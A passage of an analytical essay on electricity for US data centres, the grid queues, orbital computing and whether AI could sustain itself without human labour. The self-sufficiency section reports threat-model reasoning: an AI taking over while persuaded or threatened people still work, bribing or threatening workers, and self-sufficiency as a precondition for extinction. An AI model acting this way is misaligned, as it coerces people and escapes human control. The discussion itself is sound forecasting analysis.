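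To turn the queue into demand, we need to guess what share of each group will be built, allowing for duplicates, and how much of its requested power a finished site will use. ERCOT found in 2025 that data centres already on its grid had peaked at only about half of what they had requested. Suppose developers build 80% of the base load, 25% of the studied load and none of the rest:

- 66.4 GW × 80% = 53 GW
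- 127.9 GW × 25% = 32 GW
- 53 + 32 = 85 GW of connections
- 85 GW × 50% = about 43 GW of peak demand

If they build only 50% of the first of those groups and 10% of the second, the load is 23 GW. If they build all of the base load, half of the studied load and a tenth of the excluded projects, it is 80 GW. The range is wide because the shares are guesses, but even the high case is about a sixth of the total ERCOT sorted.

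The completion rate for power plants leads to a similar estimate. Only 13% of the generating capacity that developers applied to connect to American grids between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024, according to Berkeley Lab. The same share of 474 GW would be 62 GW of connections, or 31 GW of peak demand if sites again used half of what they requested. The share could be higher for data centres because their owners have far more money, or lower because the rush to apply has been so extreme.

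None of these totals has a date. EPRI projected a little over 50 GW of AI capacity for the whole United States in 2030, so Texas alone would probably not reach even 43 GW until well into the 2030s.

Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas utility commission, has said of the queue that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". The audit should show how much of it won't, though outsiders may not be able to check the findings. About 95% of the projects answered ERCOT's questions, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to publish their answers by early December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

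### Federal rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has little authority over ERCOT, because the Texas grid is almost entirely separate from its neighbours. Elsewhere, FERC regulates six regional grid operators. The largest, PJM, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and its territory includes the data centres of northern Virginia.

In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer new kinds of service to data centres built next to a power plant. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* describes three kinds. A data centre can take whatever spare power the grid has until the utility finishes the upgrades for a full connection. It can buy a fixed number of megawatts, which it must not exceed. Or it can buy a fixed amount that the grid operator may interrupt.

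Under the old rules, a 500 MW data centre beside a 400 MW power plant might have had to pay for, and wait for, a 500 MW grid connection. Now it can buy just 100 MW of grid capacity, as long as it can cut its demand to 100 MW the moment the plant fails. This reduces the need for power lines, but if the plant already existed, the rest of the grid loses 400 MW of supply.

On 18 June 2026 FERC told all six operators to show that their rules for large loads were adequate or propose new ones, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load* (2026). The order followed a request from the Energy Department, which wanted faster connections for loads above 20 MW.

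FERC has been less willing to let operators treat data centres differently from other customers. PJM proposed in 2026 that large users could connect quickly without new generation to match their demand if they agreed to cut their use before a grid emergency. FERC rejected the plan on 9 October because it intruded on the states' control of retail rates and seemed to discriminate against large loads. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* reports that FERC did approve a register of users of 50 MW or more, which should make duplicate requests easier to spot.

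### The PJM capacity auction

The grid operator PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. The July 2026 auction covered the year starting in June 2028. The price hit its legal cap of $325 per megawatt per day, but the region was still 6,831 MW short of what it needs to limit shortages to one event in ten years, according to PJM (2026). PJM can probably still meet demand, but with less capacity in reserve.

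Only 525 MW of the capacity the auction bought came from new plants and upgrades to old ones, partly because of the price. At $325 per megawatt per day, a plant earns about $119 per kilowatt per year from the auction. A new gas plant costs about $2,500 per kilowatt. If investors and lenders need a tenth of that back every year, the auction pays less than half of the $250 they need. Turbines are also sold out for years, so a higher price couldn't bring many more plants by 2028.

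A 1 GW data centre pays a capacity charge of roughly $119 million a year, only about 0.3% of the cost of building it, but other customers pay the same capacity price. In the first half of 2026, data centres added about $11 to a total wholesale cost of $114.50 per megawatt-hour, according to Monitoring Analytics' *MARKET MONITOR FINDS PJM WHOLESALE ELECTRICITY MARKETS COMPETITIVE* (2026). The firm, PJM's independent watchdog, wants data centres to bring their own new generation.

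PJM also planned a one-time purchase of up to 6,831 MW from new plants, with contracts of up to 15 years and an average price of up to $555 per megawatt per day. FERC accepted the plan in September but suspended it until 28 February 2027, partly over who should pay, as National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* explains.

By then PJM may need much less. Utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the purchase could shrink by more than 90%, to 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The region's total requirement is about 156 GW, so a 4% fall in it would remove most of the shortage. A shortage this sensitive to the forecast is weak evidence that America is running out of power. Consumer advocates have asked FERC to postpone PJM's next auction,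 due on 9–15 December, for much the same reason.

### Generating on site

The most direct way round the queue is to build a power plant next to the data centre. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, much faster than the utility could reinforce the local grid, and ran it largely on mobile gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, counted 35 of them in the spring of 2025, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. A new substation began supplying 150 MW that May, months after the chips had started running. Neighbours complained about the pollution, and the county later issued a permit for 15 turbines.

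Chevron is working on a bigger project in West Texas, a gas plant for Microsoft with no grid connection. Chevron said in late 2025 that the plant would start with 2.5 GW in 2027 and might expand to 5 GW.

Plants like these need spare machines, because they can't draw power from the grid when one breaks. A 200 MW site could run on eight 25 MW turbines, but its operator would probably want ten. Small turbines also burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a large combined-cycle plant.

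AI companies accept this because idle chips cost them even more. If a 1 GW site has $25 billion of servers that stay competitive for five years, waiting a year for power wastes about $5 billion of the servers' value. At $2,500 per kilowatt, 1.2 GW of gas plants would cost $3 billion, so on-site power is worth buying even if it saves only a year.

### Using less at peak hours

Norris and colleagues (2025), in the Duke University report *Rethinking Load Growth*, calculated how much new load American grids could take if it cut back in the few hours of highest demand:

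| Energy the new load gives up in a year | New load | Hours with some reduction | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The percentages are shares of the electricity the new load would use if it ran at full power all year. A quarter of a percent is equivalent to shutting the new load down completely for 22 hours. The data centres would only have to cut part of their use at a time, so the reduction would be spread over about 85 hours. In nearly 90% of those hours, they could keep at least half of the new load running.

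To get these figures, the researchers took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions that cover 95% of American peak demand. They added a constant load to that demand and assumed that each region could always serve as much as its past seasonal peaks. They left out the limits of individual transmission lines, so 76 GW of room in the country doesn't mean there is room at any particular substation. The estimate also assumes that the plants that met past peaks are still there. PJM's shortfall shows that this assumption isn't safe everywhere.

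The report finds room in Texas for about 10 GW at 0.5%, less than a sixth of the base load in ERCOT's list. Flexibility could get data centres due in the first few years connected sooner, but it can't make room for the whole queue.

The technology seems to work on a small scale. In Phoenix in May 2025, the start-up Emerald AI used software to slow less urgent jobs on 256 GPUs in an Oracle data centre. Power use fell by 25% for three hours while the urgent jobs ran normally. A cluster that size draws well under 1 MW, and a company might be less willing to slow a gigawatt of chips in the middle of a training run. It could run its backup generators instead, where its air permit allows. The US government estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation.

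### Splitting the work between sites

Ten sites with 200 MW to spare are easier to find than one with 2 GW. Inference is easy to split across sites, since a request can go to any site that holds a copy of the model. Training is harder to split, though developers already do it. Microsoft designed its Fairwater site near Atlanta, which opened in October 2025, to train models together with its Wisconsin site about 700 miles away. A signal takes about 6 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre. Microsoft says it added 120,000 miles of fibre to its American network in about a year.

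In 2025 Epoch AI sketched a 10 GW training run spread over about two dozen sites and nearly 5,000 kilometres of network. It judged the plan feasible and found that the network would add only a small part of the total cost. Splitting a cluster across sites could also let a company avoid the Texas pause, because sites under 75 MW fall below ERCOT's threshold, though a 2 GW cluster would need 27 of them.

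Smaller sites do not relieve a regional shortage of power plants. They could also make the queues less reliable, because a developer who needs ten sites may well apply for thirty.

### Data centres in orbit

A satellite can avoid grids and local opposition. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, it is almost always in sunlight, so it needs only small batteries. That sunlight is about 36% stronger than the level at which manufacturers rate their panels on Earth. A panel in the American Southwest averages about a quarter of its rated output, so the same panel in orbit would produce a little over five times as much electricity. Google estimates up to eight times as much.

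There is no air in space to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it:

- Heat radiated per square metre = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × *T*⁴

Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates, with a maximum of 1, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. A radiator panel with an emissivity of 0.9 at 60°C radiates about 630 watts per square metre from each side, or 1,260 watts per square metre of panel. Radiating one gigawatt would take about 0.8 square kilometres of panels, or somewhat more with heat from the Sun and the Earth. At 20°C it would take 1.3 square kilometres. Both areas are smaller than that of the solar panels, which would cover more than 3 square kilometres at 22% efficiency. Cooling is therefore possible, though critics sometimes claim otherwise, but it adds pumps, pipes and weight.

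In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. In March Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, applied to launch 51,600. Google plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027 and has described a cluster of 81 satellites flying within about a kilometre of one another.

The hardware launched by the end of 2025 was tiny by comparison. A Chinese group launched 12 computing satellites in May 2025, mainly to process data in orbit. In November, Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia H100 and used it to train a very small language model. Radiation may be manageable. When Google fired protons at one of its TPUs, the memory began to show irregularities only at almost three times the dose Google expects over five years in orbit.

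Launch is the main problem. Google based its cost estimate on a Starlink communications satellite, which weighs about 20.5 kilograms for each kilowatt of power. SpaceX is aiming for 10 kilograms. The table shows the cost of launching 1 GW:

| Launch price per kilogram | At 10 kg per kW | At 20.5 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|
| $3,600 (Google's figure for SpaceX's Falcon 9) | $36 billion | $74 billion |
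| $500 | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| $200 | $2 billion | $4 billion |

SpaceX's target looks very optimistic. A standard Nvidia rack of 72 GB200 processors weighs about 1.36 tonnes and draws around 120 kW, which is 11 kilograms per kilowatt before adding solar panels, radiators or the satellite itself.

The main saving from putting a data centre in orbit is electricity. At PJM's total wholesale cost of $114.50 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt costs about $1 billion a year, or $5 billion over a satellite's five-year life. That would cover the launch if the launch price were about $500 per kilogram with SpaceX's target weight, or $245 with Google's. This calculation generously assumes that a satellite costs no more to build than the equivalent building on the ground. It also assumes that the satellite never needs repair.

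Published estimates are close to this. Google finds that orbit becomes roughly competitive at a launch price of $200 per kilogram, which it thinks could be reached by the mid-2030s, while Starcloud's chief executive says $500 would be enough. Both have a commercial interest in orbital data centres. Andrew McCalip, an aerospace engineer who published a cost model in late 2025, found that a gigawatt in orbit would cost around three times as much as one on the ground.

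Launch prices would therefore have to fall by a factor of about 7 to 18 before data centres in orbit could compete on cost. A company that only wants to avoid waiting for a grid connection can buy gas turbines for less. SpaceX talks of eventually adding 100 GW a year, which would mean launching a million tonnes of satellites annually at its target weight per kilowatt. Its Falcon rockets made about 165 flights in 2025 and could have carried less than 3,000 tonnes in total.

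## Whether AI could sustain itself without human labour

People build and repair every power station and data centre on Earth, and a data centre in orbit would need people to build its replacement about every five years. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after all humans suddenly died. The population includes the chips the AI runs on, the power stations and factories that supply them, and the robots that would do the work people do now. A copy is another instance of the AI running at the same time, so more copies need more hardware or more efficient software.

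Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* about when AI could sustain itself. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

### AGI, electricity and ownership

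OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Definitions like this describe what a system can do, but self-sufficiency also depends on where people have put it to work. Suppose an AI could guide a robot through a gas-turbine repair as well as any technician, but utilities still employed technicians and owned no robots. The AI might count as AGI, yet it would probably lose its power supply if the technicians died, although Cotra allows that it might improvise.

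She sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage of her definition. Once AI can do every job involved in its own production, she expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate those jobs, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects otherwise disagrees with her about the future, and people arguing over the meaning of AGI often miss such disagreements.

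A gigawatt data centre and an AI-owned steelworks would both stop without their human workers, so neither high electricity use nor legal ownership makes an AI self-sufficient. A population of AIs could also be self-sufficient without legally owning anything.

AI could also gain a great deal of power long before it was self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it could plausibly take over the world while people, persuaded or threatened, still did the physical work. But an AI that killed everyone before it could sustain itself would soon stop running, so she treats self-sufficiency as a precondition for AI causing human extinction.

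### What the machines would have to do

To sustain itself without human labour, AI would first have to keep the power on. Control systems already adjust power stations second by second, and operators run many wind, solar and hydroelectric sites remotely, but people still do the repairs. Every few years a crew opens each gas turbine to replace its hottest parts, and a nuclear plant brings in around a thousand extra workers when it refuels. Gas plants also depend on wells, pipelines and compressors, which need their own crews.

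Solar farms with batteries would probably last longest without people. They need no fuel, and the panels lose only about half a percent of their output each year, though the inverters that convert their current often fail after 10 to 15 years. Machines have started to do some of the construction. The Italian company Comau has a mobile factory that installs the frames for solar panels in the field, according to a caption in *Press Releases* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body.

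Data centres come next, and software already handles most of their faults. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and staff had to step in to any great extent only three times. But the software mostly restarts the job without the broken part. A technician still has to replace it. About 200 of the interruptions came from faulty chips or their memory:

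- 200 ÷ 16,384 chips = 1.2% in 54 days
- 1.2% × 365 ÷ 54 = about 8% a year

If all those faults were permanent and nobody replaced anything, half the chips would still work after about eight years. Many faulty chips recover after a restart, so the chips could last longer, but pumps, power supplies and network switches also fail.

An AI population could grow during those years even as it lost chips. Cotra suggests that the AIs would begin by making themselves smaller and more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Better methods have recently cut the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. If the AIs could keep up that pace, the same chips would hold three times as many copies after a year, which would far outweigh the loss of 8% of the chips. They would eventually run out of software improvements and need new hardware, but they might have several years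 to get a chip factory working.

Spare parts are a problem much sooner. The International Federation of Robotics counted a record 5 million industrial robots in factories in 2025, or one for every 66 manufacturing workers. Even South Korea, the most automated country, has nine workers per robot. The robots mostly weld, paint, lift and assemble, while people load materials, change tools and deal with faults. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has run parts of its own factory unattended for up to 30 days at a time. But Fanuc makes a narrow range of products, and a power station contains thousands of different parts from hundreds of suppliers.

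Mining is already partly automated. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains in the Australian outback from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 km away, but crews at the mines still maintain the trucks and load explosives into the blast holes. Lee expects jobs like these to last because they are scattered across many places. If a Chilean mine needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. He says the same of the people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or crawl under floors to connect them.

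Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter a plan for self-sustaining industry on the Moon that puts these jobs in a similar order of difficulty. The machines would go through six generations of manufacturing. The first would make gases, water, crude metals and solar cells, and only the sixth would make all its own electronics.

### Could they make chips?

In a modern chip plant, or fab, overhead vehicles carry silicon wafers between machines that run largely by themselves. People mostly maintain the machines and work out why a batch has gone wrong.

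The hardest machine to replace is the one that prints circuit patterns on chips. The most advanced type, made only by the Dutch company ASML, uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which it produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees, and those suppliers have suppliers of their own. The German company Carl Zeiss is the only source of the machine's mirrors. According to a blog post on longform.social, ASML had €1.9 billion in loans to Zeiss at the end of 2025, partly to expand Zeiss's factories, and considers a second supplier for such parts uneconomic.

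Keeping existing machines running would be easier than building new ones, but it takes constant work. A quarter of ASML's sales in 2025, €8.2 billion of €32.7 billion, came from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already had. Its engineers now use AI to diagnose faults in the field, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, though they still make the repairs. The company reuses about 90% of the parts that come back from customers and its own factory. A self-sufficient AI population could also reuse parts, and could take them from some machines to repair others.

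An AI population could also do without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Nvidia's A100 chip, from 2020, was made using only deep ultraviolet light, an older technology. It performs about 0.78 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, against 2.25 trillion for the newer B200, so a population that could make only A100s would need about three times as much power for the same computing. That would be a serious burden, but machines that can build solar farms could still sustain themselves.

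ASML also dominates the older deep-ultraviolet technology. Tom's Hardware calls it the only supplier of advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, although Nikon of Japan also sells some. Using even older technology would widen the choice of suppliers. Google's first TPU, from 2015, had much larger circuits but performed 1.2 trillion simple 8-bit operations per joule, about a quarter as many as a B200. However, it read its memory at less than 1/200 of the B200's speed, which would make it close to useless for a large language model. Making fast memory might therefore be a bigger obstacle than printing small circuits.

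Even a fab with old equipment needs extremely pure silicon, gases and chemicals. Workers melt the silicon in crucibles of high-purity quartz, much of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Older chips are easier to make, but they still require a long supply chain and people who know how to run it.

### How many robots there are

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimate how many robots the world makes and how fast output is growing:

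| | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Industrial arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | about 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Industrial arms already do useful work, so their slow growth is better evidence of how quickly factories have been automating. The federation's newer figures show slightly faster growth. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. At that rate, annual installations would double in under seven years.

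Humanoid robot output kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same 2025 figure as Epoch AI. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), and Counterpoint Research (2026) expected more than 50,000 for the whole year. That would be about three times the 2025 total, or a doubling time of a little over seven months. Doubling every six months would have brought the total to 64,000.

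Few of these robots do industrial work. According to Counterpoint, entertainment, research and training-data collection accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, while manufacturing and warehouses accounted for 18%, or about 4,000 robots. Factories install about 75 times as many ordinary industrial robots in half a year. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, but "commercial" may well include robots that perform at shopping centres. IT之家 reports that most growth in the third quarter came from places such as theme parks and shops, while factory and warehouse projects were still trials.

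The federation counted only about 7,000 humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025, because it included just full-size models for professional use. Carmakers, among the keenest customers, were testing single- or double-digit numbers per plant, its secretary general says in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

### How many there could be by 2030

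Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand became almost unlimited. They start with earlier emergencies. American fighter-plane production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it, so growth sped up by a factor of 2.2. In the cases they consider most comparable, the factor was between 1.4 and 2.2. For humanoids, they assume output of 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, by then doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year:

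- Low: 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5-fold a year, and 200,000 × 3.5³ = 9 million
- High: 2.5 × 2.2 = 5.5-fold a year, and 200,000 × 5.5³ = 33 million

They round this to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030. The estimate depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Ukraine's war sped up world production of small attack drones by a factor of only 1.2, while American synthetic rubber production went from no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year.

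Their second method gives lower numbers because it is based on what a factory needs. A new plant takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though owners can convert a car plant in six to ten months. The scarcest components are reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slower, stronger movement. The world makes about 3 million a year of one important type, and a fairly simple humanoid uses six, which limits output to 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand led manufacturers to expand reducer production 10- to 30-fold, they could supply enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year.

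Given both limits, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5–3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 after such a shock, and 5–10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Forecasts without a shock are far lower. IDC (2026) expects 510,000 in 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million, as The Straits Times reports.

The study's assumption about factory output looks optimistic. To estimate floor space, Denain and Rivière assume that the American company Agility Robotics makes 6,000 humanoids a year at its factory, which is 60% of its target. The factory currently makes 150–500. The assumed output per square foot is close to that of car plants, so it may be reasonable for a mature industry, but no humanoid maker has achieved it yet.

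The study also leaves out robots that build robots, and it assumes human managers and engineers instead of a superintelligent AI. Either change could speed up production once many capable robots were at work. In the study's factories, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000–120,000 to run them, not counting workers at the component makers. Tesla and Figure, another American manufacturer, plan production lines that use robots, according to Counterpoint. Figure says it has gone from making one humanoid a day to one an hour.

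Would 5–15 million a year be enough? Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Take 30 million, and suppose that one robot replaces two of them because it can work at night:

- 30 million people ÷ 2 = 15 million robots
- If each lasts three years, 5 million replacements a year
- If each lasts one year, 15 million replacements a year

Replacing worn-out robots would use up Epoch AI's entire aggressive range, and 2026 shipments would cover 1% or less of the replacements needed. The starting figure is a guess, and better stationary machinery could greatly reduce it. Still, the calculation shows why Lee cares so much about how long a robot lasts.

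### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this tacit knowledge because it is worth money, and that more intelligent AI will be able to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments.

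Toyota is trying something like her first answer. It has about 18,000 master craftsmen, and it wants robots to learn from its workers and share what they learn between factories, according to 李's *丰田计划在制造业务中部署40万台机器人，助力生产自动化*. Мінфін's *400 тисяч роботів на заводах Toyota* (2026) reports that Toyota's robot ELEY learned to fold T-shirts after about 1,500 repetitions over two weeks. The plan covers 400,000 robots, many of them ordinary industrial ones, and Toyota says they will assist workers.

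Sharing skills would be a huge advantage, since a human apprentice can't copy a skill to 60 factories overnight. But a fault that occurs in a chip machine once a year doesn't provide 1,500 repetitions. For rare faults, Cotra has to rely on her second answer, which nobody has tested in a real fab.

They also disagree about whether hardware or software limits robots more. Lee stresses the human hand's fine control and dense sense of touch. Cotra thinks software is the bigger problem, as it was for self-driving cars. Robot hands seem to be improving. AgiLink, a Chinese company, says it has made more than 15,000 and now sells one that can feel across its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. Denain and Rivière add that robots with good software have done precise work with simple grippers. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable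 robots with poor hands could do most jobs, though people might first have to fit existing machines with larger knobs.

Many humanoid robots still need a human operator, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Operating a robot remotely can show whether its body or its software limits the work it can do. If a skilled technician can repair a pump through the robot, the body is good enough and only the software is missing. If the technician fails, a more capable AI will probably fail too until someone builds a better robot.

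Lee worries about repairs at least as much as about hands. If a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and other robots need 10 hours to fix it, including the time to make the parts, repairs take a tenth of the fleet's labour. If they need 100 hours, the fleet has no time for other work. The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot also calls long-term maintenance an entirely separate challenge from building a prototype, in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*.

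Lee and Cotra disagree about whether automating the last few percent of the work would be profitable. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with cheap machines fixed to the floor and pay a person to do the rest, such as carrying a box of parts to the robot. He points to the delivery robots he wrote about six years earlier, which worked well but still haven't spread everywhere. Cotra replies that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can produce, and that the industry could build more chip factories in more countries if AI and robots could replace scarce workers.

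Cotra is probably right about chip factories, where skilled people are scarce and output is extremely valuable. Lee's argument is stronger for the mines and parts makers earlier in the supply chain, since a company gains little by replacing its last low-paid worker. If robots did 99% of the work of 30 million people, the rest would still take 300,000 people. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these scattered jobs eventually, much as one language model learned to write both essays and code. BMW is already testing a humanoid robot, AEON, on Lee's own example. It brings materials to the production line in Leipzig, though BMW Group says it is there to support people.

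Self-sufficiency might not require humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine a superintelligent AI directing laboratory research and inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria show that self-copying machines this small can exist. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find an alternative to humanoids, but thinks the technology could take decades to develop. There is hardly any evidence either way, because nobody has designed such a machine capable of industrial work.

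In a third arrangement, people would wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI told them. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. It could give AI control of an economy, though it wouldn't count as self-sufficiency. An AI that needed only a few hundred people could perhaps bribe or threaten them, but Lee doubts that even thousands of people would be enough.

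Lee and Cotra each name developments that would change their minds within two or three years. Lee would move towards Cotra's view if humanoid robots quickly became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair. Cotra would expect a longer wait if robots got no better at coping with small surprises, or if machines didn't take over more of the work of making chips and power. If specialised machines spread through chip factories while humanoids stayed rare, Cotra would count that as progress, but Lee would take it as proof that people were still essential.

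The 2026 shipments meet the first of Lee's conditions but provide little evidence about repairs. Cotra would most like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and count, every year, how many people it can't run without. A company could start part of that work now by keeping its staff out of one fab or power station for a month, with a crew on standby, and recording every reason someone had to go back in.

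## How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Machines that could run the whole supply chain without people could also expand it by building more mines, factories, power stations and robots. How fast it grew would depend on how long a set of machines took to build a second set. Several researchers have estimated that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, while most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth.

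### Why workers set the limit

A common textbook formula relates a country's output to its capital (machines and buildings) and its labour:

- Output = capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 26%, because output grows with the cube root of capital and 2^(1/3) is 1.26. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds 26%. Before long, all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines. Doubling the workers as well would double output, but Binder points out that nobody can manufacture workers. He says this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing old equipment.

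Robots and chips that could do all human work would remove this limit, because factories can make them. Doubling the number of machines of every kind, including those that replace workers, would double output, and the extra output could go into the next doubling.

Growth of this kind needs no new inventions. In standard theory, the richest countries grow only as fast as they find new ideas, but the theory assumes that factories can't produce workers. Trammell and Korinek, who survey the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself. Automating research would speed up this rise but might not be enough to cause it.

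In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson modelled machines that could replace workers and found that growth might rise tenfold or more. Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, made a similar case in a 2023 interview.

### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for fast growth in physical production once machines can do all the work of making more machines. They describe how one might unfold in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect it to begin after AI has taken over much research and office work, because those tasks are entirely digital and people have recorded far more data on how to do them than on physical work.

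In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces and reorganises their firms. Davidson and Hadshar think physical output could rise about tenfold. They get this figure by multiplying three guesses: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs.

Tenfold looks much too high. The threefold gain comes from comparing the best firms with the average, but part of that gap reflects location, pricing and errors in the data, which AI couldn't fix. Binder looked at a similar gap between manufacturing plants and judged that AI could close only about a third of it. Existing machines also limit the gain, since by his figures running every American plant every hour of the week would only about double the output of the country's equipment.

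Robots then replace the human workers. No single robot has to copy itself, as long as the factories together can make everything in them. The machines could also eventually become very small, and small things generally copy themselves faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take a doubling time of days or weeks as a rough upper limit on speed. These animals show that fast self-copying is possible, but they don't have to build steelworks, as an automated economy would. In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill also discuss doubling times of a week.

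### Two rough estimates of a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time for the robot stage in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, factories take about two years to add as much value as their equipment and buildings are worth. If they put each new machine to work immediately, compounding would shorten the doubling time to about 1.4 years (0.69 × 5.4 ÷ 2.6).

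The $2.6 trillion also has to cover labor, which is very roughly half the cost. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for this, and that much better management could shorten the doubling time by another factor of two to four. They estimate that doubling would take a year or less.

Their other estimate asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with AI as good as the best workers, do twice as much in each:

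- $40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 of work a year
- $100,000 per robot ÷ $240,000 = 0.42 years, or 5 months

But the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, most factories would be new and would have to earn back their cost in about a year. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one or two years to allow for this and for the expense of building in a hurry. They then shorten it again because AI would do the design and management cheaply.

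These estimates do little more than rule out a month or a decade, because they depend on so many large adjustments in both directions. At one point Davidson and Hadshar themselves say "a few years" instead of one year.

They also expect growth to speed up, because an industry usually gets cheaper as it makes more. Looking at past industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the cost of a robot halved, which would double the growth rate. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every three:

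- Doublings 1–3: 3 years
- Doublings 4–6: 1.5 years
- Doublings 7–9: 0.75 years

The total time approaches six years as the doublings continue. If costs halved with every doubling, it would approach two years, and if they halved every five doublings, it would approach ten. A real economy would run short of energy or land before it could follow this curve for long. The cost data also come from industries that grew over decades, and some of what their engineers learned probably depended on time as well as on how much they produced.

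### The Von Neumann growth rate

A more careful estimate has to include every industry that supplies the others. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1930s how to find the fastest steady rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. In a simple form, the condition is:

- *x* = *Ax* + (*g* + *d*)*Kx*

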